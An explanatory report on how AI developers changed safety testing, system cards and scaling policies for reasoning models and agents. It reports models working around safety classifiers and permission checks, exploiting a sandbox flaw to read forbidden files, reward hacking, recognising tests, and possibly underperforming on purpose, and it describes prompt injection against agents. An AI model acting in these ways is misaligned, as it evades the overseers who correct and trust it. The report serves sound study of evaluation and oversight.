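# How AI developers changed their safety processes for reasoning models and agents

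## What reasoning models changed, and how developers checked safety before them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text using patterns learned from an enormous amount of text. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new model for harmful behaviour and dangerous abilities before they release it, and add protections where the tests show a need. They developed most of these routines between 2022 and mid-2024, when the typical product was a chatbot that replied immediately to a typed question. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a *reasoning model*, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Developers soon turned such models into *agents* by connecting them to web browsers, code interpreters and other software and letting them work alone for many steps. The models became far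 more useful, and several assumptions behind the older safety checks no longer held.

### How developers checked a chat model

The simplest checks were question-and-answer tests. A tester collects hundreds or thousands of prompts, runs them through the model, and has a grader (often another model) mark the replies. The model should refuse prompts that ask for something harmful but answer those that only sound harmful, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a running program. OpenAI (2024) still relied on such tests in the *OpenAI o1 System Card*, along with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and about four thousand factual questions to measure how often a model makes things up. These tests are cheap to run and repeatable, so a developer can compare a new model with the last one, but they cover only what somebody thought of in advance.

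Red-teaming fills part of that gap. In security work, where the term comes from, a "red team" plays the attacker and looks for weaknesses. OpenAI has brought in outsiders to do this since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). For GPT-4, it began recruiting experts in August 2022, seven months before launch, and let them attack early versions of the model. The company cautioned in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the exercise was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that the findings can depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model has.

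The developer then writes up the tests in a *system card*, a report it publishes with the model. Some companies call this a model card. It outlines how the company trained the model, what it tested for, what it found and where the model falls short. In 2023 and early 2024, publishing a card was voluntary, and the company that sold the model also chose what to put in it.

### The first scaling policies

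A *scaling policy* is a developer's published set of rules for which capabilities require which protections. It commits the developer to act on test results, which tests and cards alone don't do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, as it recounts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The core of a scaling policy is an if-then commitment. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, if a model can meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological or chemical weapon, the developer must tighten its security, control access and monitor use in real time. People can agree on such commitments even if they disagree about when a dangerous ability will arrive.

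Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) was the first such policy and took effect on 19 September 2023. It was modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities that are not yet reliable enough to matter. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded half the time on a list of tasks that a self-replicating program would need to perform. A model that reached a given level needed protection against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and against misuse while in service. When Anthropic announced the policy, it compared it to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product goes on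 sale.

OpenAI (2023) followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December, and Google DeepMind (2024) published its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* on 17 May. All three companies have since revised their rules, but the first versions were in place when reasoning models arrived.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Catastrophic misuse; autonomous replication | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; automated AI research |
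| Thresholds | AI Safety Levels, with ASL-4 and above left for later | Low, medium, high and critical risk in each category | "Critical Capability Levels" in each domain |
| When to test | Every 4-fold rise in effective compute, and every 3 months | As often as needed, including at every rise of more than 2-fold in effective compute or major algorithmic breakthrough | Aim: every 6-fold rise in effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning |
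| If protections lag behind | Pause training or delay deployment | No deployment above "medium" risk after safeguards; no further development above "high" | Put deployment or development on hold, or add further measures such as more precise tests |

"Effective compute" is roughly the amount of computing it would have taken to train a model of a given ability if training methods had not improved. Anthropic explained that it scheduled tests by effective compute because a company can't test continuously, so a model might pass a threshold between two rounds of testing. It therefore intended its tests to give a warning about six-fold in effective compute before the point of real danger, and tested at every four-fold increase so that at least one test would fall inside that buffer.

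That arithmetic works if a model's abilities come mainly from training and grow at a fairly steady rate. The companies did allow for other sources of improvement. Anthropic and Google DeepMind added quarterly tests to catch improvements from fine-tuning, OpenAI's wording about breakthroughs could plausibly cover a new way of training, and all three planned to work hard at *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show the most it can do in testing. However, Google DeepMind aimed to have its framework running by early 2025, some months after o1-preview came out.

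GPT-4o, OpenAI's last major chat model before o1-preview, shows how these parts worked together. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI ran its Preparedness tests on the model during training and again before launch. An internal advisory group rated the model borderline "medium" for persuasion and "low" in every other category. The highest category rating set the overall rating, so GPT-4o counted as medium, which was low enough for OpenAI to release it.

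### How a reasoning model works

OpenAI announced o1-preview on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The announcement gave few details of the training beyond its general method, reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a much fuller public account of its own reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

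DeepSeek started from an ordinary language model and set it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as competition mathematics with a single final number, or programming tasks that come with tests. A template told the model to write its reasoning first and its answer afterwards. For each problem the model produced sixteen attempts. Fixed rules gave an attempt a reward for a correct answer and another for keeping to the format, and the training algorithm then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

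advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Apart from the format reward, a right attempt earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If four of the sixteen attempts are right, the average of these rewards is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the model to make the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, then repeats the process with new problems for about ten thousand steps.

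The reward for a correct answer does not depend on how the model reached it. DeepSeek never showed this experimental version, R1-Zero, how to reason, but its written reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, grew steadily longer during training, and the model began to check earlier steps and start again with a different approach. Its accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use another neural network to grade the reasoning problems because it had found that models learn to exploit such graders in long training runs. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The finished model, R1, went through further stages that made its reasoning readable and trained it to be helpful and harmless.

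After training, a user can also get better answers from a reasoning model by using more *inference compute*, the computing that goes into running a model rather than training it. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME exams, while the full o1 model solved 74% with one attempt at each. o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer out of 64 attempts, and to 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000.

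An agent combines a model with a *scaffold*, software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. The model reads its goal, chooses a next step, issues a command (open this page, run this code) and reads the result, then repeats this until it finishes or gets stuck. Developers had also built agents from chat models, but models that can't recover from their own mistakes tend to fail at long tasks. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning had made o1 better at noticing its mistakes and trying another approach.

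### What changed in the threat surface

The *threat surface* of an AI system is all the ways people can misuse or attack it, or its own behaviour can cause harm. Reasoning and tools enlarged this surface in several ways.

A reasoning model's ability depends on how much computing it uses on each problem. The o1 score above rose by nineteen points when OpenAI increased that computing, with no change to the model. A developer that tests with a small compute budget could therefore clear a model that a patient attacker with a larger budget could push over a threshold. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) warns that many evaluations still use one restrictive budget, so a low score may reflect the test more than the model. A testing schedule based on training compute would not catch this problem, because the model can score higher without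 further training.

A reasoning model's chain of thought is both safety evidence and a hazard. Before o1, OpenAI said, a model's inner workings were available only as "large blocks of illegible numbers". With o1, OpenAI could search plain language for signs of, say, an intention to deceive the user. But it showed users only a summary, partly for competitive reasons, so outsiders could not check the original. It also conceded that nobody knew whether the text accurately reflects how the model reaches its answer. Training can also make the evidence less reliable. OpenAI held that it must not train the chain of thought to comply with its content policies, since the model might then stop writing its reasoning down unaltered. DeepSeek instead applied its harmlessness reward to the whole response, including the reasoning.

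With a chatbot, developers worried about misuse by the user. An agent that reads web pages and emails also takes in text from strangers, which may contain instructions meant for the agent. This is called *prompt injection*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists defences against it, and against the hijacking of agents that can follow, among its research priorities. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against an injected instruction that looks innocent, such as one to forward a file.

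An agent can also run a destructive command unprompted, whereas a chatbot can only suggest one for a person to run. Harm may build up over a series of steps that each look ordinary, and a test that grades one reply to one prompt will miss it. OpenAI had anticipated some of this in 2023. On its scale for model autonomy, "low" meant a model that takes single actions on explicit instruction, and "medium" meant one that chains actions together and acquires resources, such as by renting a server.

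Any behavioural test assumes that the model acts the same way in the test as it would in real use. Bengio and colleagues reported that by early 2026 it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. Anthropic had raised the possibility in its first policy, but as a problem for some future ASL-4 model, two levels above Claude 2, that might conceal its abilities.

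Release used to be the natural time to check a model's safety, since a chatbot without users could do little harm unless somebody stole it. An agent can do damage inside the company that built it, where it may have access to code and computing power long before customers can use it. It may already be using tools during training. Anthropic's 2023 policy named a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use" as a risk, but its promise to log and monitor internal use applied only from ASL-3 upwards. The stakes of internal use have grown since then because, as Casper and colleagues note, leading developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, including in safety evaluations.

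Finally, DeepSeek made the weights of its reasoning model R1 public in January 2025, along with smaller models it had trained on R1's output. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests and close the accounts of people who misuse it, but it can't do either for copies that other people run. Those people can also train the model further to remove its refusals, a danger that Google DeepMind had cited in 2024 as a reason to guard weights against theft. Casper and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones in mid-2026. If that is right, safeguards on a closed model may delay the spread of a dangerous ability by months rather than prevent it.

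Developers had to change most of the safety routines they had used for chatbots. They had to report more in their system cards, measure dangerous capabilities with more compute and with tools, and test for deception and cheating. They also needed ways to monitor chains of thought, and safeguards to protect released models against malicious web pages as well as malicious users. Their scaling policies needed new thresholds and a new schedule for evaluations, and they had to apply protections during training and internal use, before release.

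## What system cards added

System cards in 2023 and early 2024 mostly covered a chatbot's replies. Reasoning models and agents gave developers much more to write about. By September 2026, OpenAI's card was about twice as long as the one for o1 and had chapters on how the company used a model internally and how well a monitor could catch it misbehaving. Some chapters disappeared from one card to the next, though, and OpenAI added one of them a year after the model came out.

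### OpenAI's cards from o1 to GPT-6 Astra

The o1 system card of December 2024 had a section on the safety of the model's chain of thought, which an ordinary chat model would not have needed. OpenAI described a rudimentary monitor (GPT-4o with instructions to look for deception) that read the model's reasoning as well as its answers. OpenAI also checked that the summaries of the reasoning shown to users did not introduce forbidden content. Other sections covered tests by two outside groups. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested whether o1 would scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals that its developers or users did not share. METR tested how well it completed multi-step tasks as an agent.

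The *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), published eight weeks later on 31 January, omitted much of this. Its chapter on safety tests had no section on the chain of thought and nothing from Apollo or METR. Its outside evidence came from red-teamers who compared several models' answers, and from a jailbreaking contest on a platform owned by the security company Gray Swan. o3-mini was the first model OpenAI rated "medium" for autonomy, the risk METR's tests address, though OpenAI may have felt that a smaller model in an existing family needed less scrutiny.

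The next card covered deep research, an agent that runs on an early version of OpenAI's o3 model, searches the web over many steps and writes a report. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is built around a table that lists six risks and the protections against each: prompt injection, disallowed content, privacy, running code, bias and made-up facts. To protect against prompt injection, for instance, OpenAI trained the model to resist hostile instructions and stopped it from constructing its own web addresses. The second measure helps even when the first fails, because an attacker who has taken control of the agent still can't make it put a user's secret key into a web address.

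This layout makes gaps easy to spot. For most of the risks, OpenAI described the danger, the protection and a test. For the risk of running code, it said the agent's programming tool had no internet access and ran in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment), but it reported no test of either protection.

In April 2025 OpenAI (2025) issued the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the second version of its Preparedness Framework. Apollo and METR again tested the models, along with Pattern Labs, a security firm that tested hacking skills. OpenAI no longer rated persuasion, because the new framework tracked only three categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The card still had no chapter on the chain of thought, even though these models could now search the web and run code while reasoning. At about 68,000 characters, it was a little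 over half the length of o1's card.

OpenAI added the missing chapter to the online edition on 24 April 2026. It seems to have adapted the text from a newer card, because one sentence still names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the model under test. The chapter lets researchers compare o3's reasoning with that of its successors, but it came too late for anyone deciding in 2025 whether to trust o3 with a task.

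OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, is about 248,000 characters long with its appendices. It has a chapter on internal deployment (use inside the company) and another on monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour). A long chapter on alignment covers whether the model respects restrictions and reports its work honestly. Many of its tests make sense only for an agent. OpenAI looked at what the model did after an automatic reviewer blocked one of its commands, and whether it followed instructions it found on a message board for agents. OpenAI also simulated how Astra would have handled 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past use. Apollo and the UK government's AI Security Institute also ran alignment tests.

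OpenAI's system cards now disclose far more about how a model behaves but less about its training data. The o1 card described the training data in several paragraphs and separated public material from data OpenAI obtained through partnerships. The Astra card has one sentence on the subject, which mentions "diverse datasets" and filtering.

### Anthropic's 2026 cards

Anthropic's cards are longer still. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published two days before OpenAI's Astra card, has 210 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organisations it has vetted.

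The alignment chapter is the longest, at 49 pages. The chapter on Anthropic's scaling policy has 31, and the one on agentic safety (misuse of agents and prompt injection) has 13. Model welfare gets 27 pages, which include how the model describes its own circumstances and whether it shows signs of distress.

For part of the alignment chapter, Anthropic monitored the model during internal use and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. Anthropic also reported that an outside partner had seen the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it should not have reached. Other sections discuss how far to trust the assessment, including whether the model might be deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic also included a review of the assessment by Claude, though it is hard to know how much weight to give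 the opinion of the system being assessed.

Few people can read this much every few weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews the major cards, called the previous one "another giant system card" in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* and skipped what had changed little since three other recent cards. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* also focuses on the changes. OpenAI has responded to the problem by publishing a short *Safety overview* of Astra separately from the full card.

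Anthropic's cards also depend on one another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, based part of its case on Opus 5 being no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had judged "very low". By 1 September, Anthropic had raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Such comparisons save much repeated work, but anyone reading the Opus 5 card today needs to know that Anthropic has since become less certain about the judgement it relies on.

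| Card | Approximate length in characters | What stood out | What was missing or cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 115,000 | Safety of the chain of thought; scheming tests by Apollo; agent tests by METR | Results from two government institutes |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 84,000 | A list of the model versions tested | Chain-of-thought, Apollo and METR sections in the safety chapter |
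| Deep research (February 2025) | 80,000 | Table of risks and protections; prompt injection; privacy | A test of the limits on running code |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | 68,000 | Apollo and METR return, with Pattern Labs | Persuasion rating; chain-of-thought chapter, until April 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 248,000 | Internal deployment; alignment; monitorability; change log | Most detail on training data; two older prompt injection tests |
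| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 392,000 | 49 pages on alignment; internal monitoring; model welfare | Full reasoning on alignment risk, which is in a separate Risk Report |

### How a developer makes a card

Developers start testing a model well before it is finished. During training they save copies of it, called checkpoints or snapshots, and test some of them. OpenAI ran automated tests on o3 throughout training and then a final round on the version it planned to launch.

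Developers, including Anthropic, also test "helpful-only" variants that they don't release to the public. These variants aren't trained to refuse, so they will attempt dangerous tasks that the released model would turn down. Testing them gives a better measure of what the model can do, while testing the version with safety training shows how it would behave for customers. Unless it states otherwise, Anthropic reports results for the final snapshots, and each section of the Fable 5.1 card specifies whether Fable or Mythos was tested. Some ambiguity remains because Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having more permissive safeguards and in another as having none.

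OpenAI sends its test results on catastrophic risks to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. Certain test scores serve as indicators, and when one reaches or nears its threshold, the panel investigates further before deciding on a risk level. As a precaution, the panel gave o1 and o3-mini the same ratings with and without protections. The second version of the Preparedness Framework added a Safeguards Report for models that reach the "High" threshold. OpenAI didn't have to write one for o3, which fell short of that level, but it described the model's protections in the system card.

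Outside testers can examine only what the developer gives them access to. Apollo could not see o1's chain of thought and had to get short summaries of it from the model. METR did not treat its result as an upper limit on o1's abilities, partly because it did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. The US and UK government institutes also tested o1, but OpenAI left their results out of the card. For o3, METR had fifteen days and access to some of OpenAI's internal results. Apollo could read Astra's chain of thought, but it had only three days of testing, with full access for two of them. Developers also keep commercial secrets. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed.

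### Which version the tests covered

The results in a system card often come from an earlier version than the released model it names, though readers will assume they belong to the released model. OpenAI ran its Preparedness tests for o1 on a "near-final" version, and METR had an earlier checkpoint. In the section on the chain of thought, OpenAI gave the rate at which its monitor flagged "o1's responses" as deceptive, but those responses came from an even earlier model, o1-preview, which it had released in September. The answers it used to check the summaries also came from o1-preview.

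In the o3-mini system card, OpenAI listed two checkpoints and stated that the red-teaming and two studies of persuasion with human participants had used the earlier one. All other results in the card came from the final model. OpenAI concluded that the earlier findings still held because the final version had the same base model and only small improvements from post-training (the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves).

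There are practical reasons to let outsiders test early versions of a model. Studies with people take weeks, and Gray Swan's contest opened on 4 January, almost four weeks before release. If outsiders could test only the finished model, the developer would have to delay the launch or give them very little time. And if they find a problem in an early version, the developer can still fix it.

How well test results from one version of a model apply to another depends on the test. What a model knows about chemistry probably changes little after a small round of post-training. Its refusals may change more, because a model learns them in post-training. Sharing a base model is also less reassuring for reasoning models than for chatbots, because much of a reasoning model's ability comes from reinforcement learning on top of that base. Versions within a family can differ noticeably, too. On a set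 of college-level hacking challenges, o1-preview solved 25% and o1 only 13%, and OpenAI attributed the gap largely to how well each followed instructions.

The o3-mini list of checkpoints was an improvement because it let readers judge each result separately. OpenAI was less precise about o3 and o4-mini. It gave outside testers both early checkpoints and launch candidates, and it grouped several checkpoints together when it reported how red-teamers had rated the models' handling of images. For Astra, OpenAI described the version Apollo tested as near-final and "representative", which readers cannot check.

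### After the release

Developers keep changing models that are already in use, so old scores go out of date. In the o1 card, GPT-4o scored 0.33 on a test in which a student tries to trick a maths tutor into giving away the answer. In the o3-mini card eight weeks later, it scored 0.62 because OpenAI had retrained it. OpenAI usually compares a new model with the current versions of its older ones, which is fair for a customer choosing between them today. But the tests and graders also change, and OpenAI warned in the Astra card that readers generally should not compare its scores with those in previous cards. Anyone tracking one measure from o1 to GPT-6 will mostly have to rely on whatever older models OpenAI chose to include.

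Developers now revise system cards after publication. OpenAI added six dated entries to Astra's change log within four weeks. It corrected health scores that a faulty set-up had distorted, described more of the limits of its alignment tests, and removed a chart it considered confusing. It also added appendices for two smaller models and for a new line of always-on agents that run on Astra, so the card now covers several products instead of one model.

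Anthropic dated its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 9 June and revised it two days later. Most of the corrections were small, but Anthropic also changed its description of one safeguard, which now sends certain requests about AI development to an Opus model. It kept some of the original text on model welfare, marked as referring to the earlier safeguard.

A dated log like this is much better than a silent edit, though it doesn't restore a chart the company has removed. The record also isn't always reliable. The online edition of the o3 and o4-mini card is dated 1 March 2024, more than a year before OpenAI released the models.

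### What a card cannot show

A new chapter in a system card shows that the company ran some tests and was willing to publish the results, but not that the results influenced the release. To establish that, a reader would need to know which results would have stopped or delayed the launch, and the company would need to have decided this before it saw the scores.

For example, OpenAI reported a substantial fall in how much a monitor could learn from Astra's chain of thought. It released the model anyway, on the grounds that Astra respected restrictions better than its predecessor. That may well have been reasonable, and OpenAI deserves credit for reporting the decline in such detail. But Apollo, which found that Astra often recognised when it was being tested, did not think the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were substantial evidence either way. OpenAI also said it would not accept a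 further decline "beyond a limit", which it did not specify.

Anthropic made a similar judgement about Mythos 5.1. In a test of automated influence campaigns, a helpful-only version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for current models and the targets were simulated people. Both objections are sensible, but they also applied before anyone ran the test, so it isn't clear what score would have counted as crossing the threshold.

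Developers sometimes connect their testing to a decision. OpenAI delayed the wider release of deep research while it did more testing, and Anthropic set Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters to block more than necessary because the model had become better at hacking. These are the companies' own accounts, but they are more informative than a table of scores because they describe what the companies did differently as a result of their measurements.

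## Measuring dangerous capabilities when results depend on time, tools and attempts

Developers need a score that reflects what a model can do before they can decide which score would stop a release. For a chatbot, the share of questions it got right when it answered each one once was a reasonable summary. An agent's score also depends on how long the tester lets it work, which tools it has and how many attempts it gets.

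### Why repeated attempts matter

Suppose a model has probability p of succeeding each time it tries a dangerous task, and the tries are independent of one another. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts (p = 0.02) and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (k = 100) is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Someone who can make 100 attempts and needs only one to work will therefore probably succeed, even though the model fails 98% of the time.

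By the same arithmetic, testers who run this model ten times have an 82% chance of seeing no successes. They would need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, which gets expensive when each run takes hours.

Real attempts are not independent, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts don't help with a task the model can't do. In an extreme case, a model might always solve one task in a set of 50 and never solve the other 49. Its average success rate is 2%, as in the example above, but after a hundred tries at every task it has still solved only 2% of them. Putting an average across many tasks into the formula therefore tends to exaggerate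 how much repeated attempts help.

The formula can also give too low a figure, because a person can study a failed attempt and give the model a hint or a better tool, which improves the odds of the next one. Repeated attempts are also more useful when the person can recognise a success. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attempt worked, while someone following a biological protocol may need weeks in a laboratory, so easy repetition is a bigger worry in cybersecurity than in biology.

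Testers can avoid some of these problems by repeating each task and reporting both the average success rate and the number of tasks the model solved at least once. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the model's hacking skills, reports both kinds of figure. Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. On longer scenarios, its average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The average shows roughly how often an attacker would succeed on the first try. The "at least once" figure is closer to what an attacker could achieve by trying repeatedly, provided the tester also states the number of tries.

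### Getting a model to show what it can do

Elicitation for an agent requires engineering work. METR starts by working out how a new model behaves, then chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the model on a larger set, kept separate because tuning the scaffold on the test tasks would inflate the score. It makes six runs per task, about a thousand in all. Afterwards it checks whether the model had enough tokens (the fragments of text that developers count to measure a model's use) and whether any successes came from reward hacking. Several people review the suspicious runs. The runs should take about a day, but software breaks and tasks need repair, so the process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

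The tasks have become more realistic. Testers now put an agent into a working environment, such as a software project or a simulated company network, and check what it has achieved by the end. Unlike a quiz, this kind of test can measure whether the agent recovers when something it tries fails. Irregular's longer scenarios, for example, test both planning and recovery.

Testers also need to state how much inference compute they allowed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) plots performance against inference compute, which avoids the single restrictive budget that McFadyen and colleagues warned about. On a simulated 32-step attack, AISI measured how many steps each model had completed at every budget up to 100 million tokens. If performance is still rising at the largest budget, the test ended before the model reached its limit. Large budgets are expensive, however. For three of the older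 models, AISI had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, so it had the least evidence at the budgets a well-funded attacker would use.

Testers use helpful-only variants of a model, or switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. The results indicate what somebody could do after stealing the model or getting past its safeguards, so the developer has to test the safeguards separately. Even without safeguards, a model may perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested, so testers need to check for that too.

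Researchers run *uplift trials* to measure what a person and a model can do together, which the methods above don't capture. They randomly assign people to different kinds of help and compare their results. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot trial in AI research. Participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

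Both groups had AI help, so METR measured what the newer model added. That is useful to know if the older model is already on sale. But if each new model is compared only with the last one, several modest improvements can add up to a large one that no single trial has measured.

### Time horizons

METR's *time horizon*, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), condenses the results of many agent tests into one figure. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes half of the tasks that take a human expert two hours. The two hours refer to the expert's working time, not the model's. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

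To find out how long the tasks take, METR pays professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then tests the model on over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero and P is one half. Because the logarithms are base 2, doubling the task's length changes that difference by one.

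For a model with h = 120 minutes and β = 1, a 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88%. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, and the model's chance of success falls to 12%. Its chance reaches 80% only for tasks of 46 minutes or less, so someone who needs reliable results could depend on it only for tasks rather shorter than two hours. For somebody planning misuse, the 12% may matter more, since ten independent attempts at an eight-hour task would give a 72% chance of at least one success.

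Published time horizons have risen quickly. METR estimated a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Later that year, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after it, reached about twelve. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra did not take the twelve-hour estimate literally.

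The interval is so wide because METR is running out of difficult tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. If the model solves nearly everything, that length is beyond most of the data, and a few results on the longest tasks can change the estimate greatly. METR enlarged its collection in January 2026, but the new version still had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do (METR, 2026). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, and its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

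Longer tasks are hard to make. To confirm that a task takes 40 hours, someone has to spend a working week on it, so METR has had to estimate times for long tasks more often than for short ones. Stringing short tasks together doesn't solve the problem, because a thousand one-hour tasks still only test whether a model can do one-hour tasks.

The choice of tasks and errors in the human times also affect the figures. In a check of its own methods, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. One way of correcting for errors in the human times would cut the horizons of leading models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. A developer would be unwise to base an important decision on whether a model's horizon is eight hours or twelve.

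Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projections were 33 times as long as the horizon from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from how Naam obtained the projections, which was by converting scores on another index. But METR agrees that its tasks differ from real work, because they are self-contained and a computer can score them. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when someone judges the work as a whole.

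This criticism weakens forecasts about jobs more than it weakens tests for dangerous abilities, because an attacker can often choose a target where success is easy to check. Hacking of that kind resembles METR's tasks more than most office work does.

### When the tasks run out

In a June 2026 release test, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but these were not enough to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. This conclusion is an expert judgement rather than a test result, because METR based it on a combination of the failures it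 had seen, past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

For the next model, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied even more on Anthropic. It based its assessment mainly on what the company supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and supplemented this with its own tests over ten working days. For Mythos 5.2 in November, METR (2026) again combined answers from Anthropic with a few tests, chiefly a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. It found that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results, but thought full automation of AI research unlikely.

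Expert judgement can cover things that no benchmark does, such as how researchers use a model from day to day, but it leaves the evaluator dependent on the developer's openness. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries for both models before METR signed off on the text. METR got much more internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR disclosed the redactions and added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have little means of checking how METR reached its conclusions.

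### Biology and the "zone of ambiguity"

A computer-based biology test can show that a model has extensive knowledge, but making a weapon also takes materials and practical skill. In its early policy, Anthropic assumed that tests would show whether a model was above or below a capability threshold. When it published the third version of the policy in February 2026, Anthropic admitted that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected.

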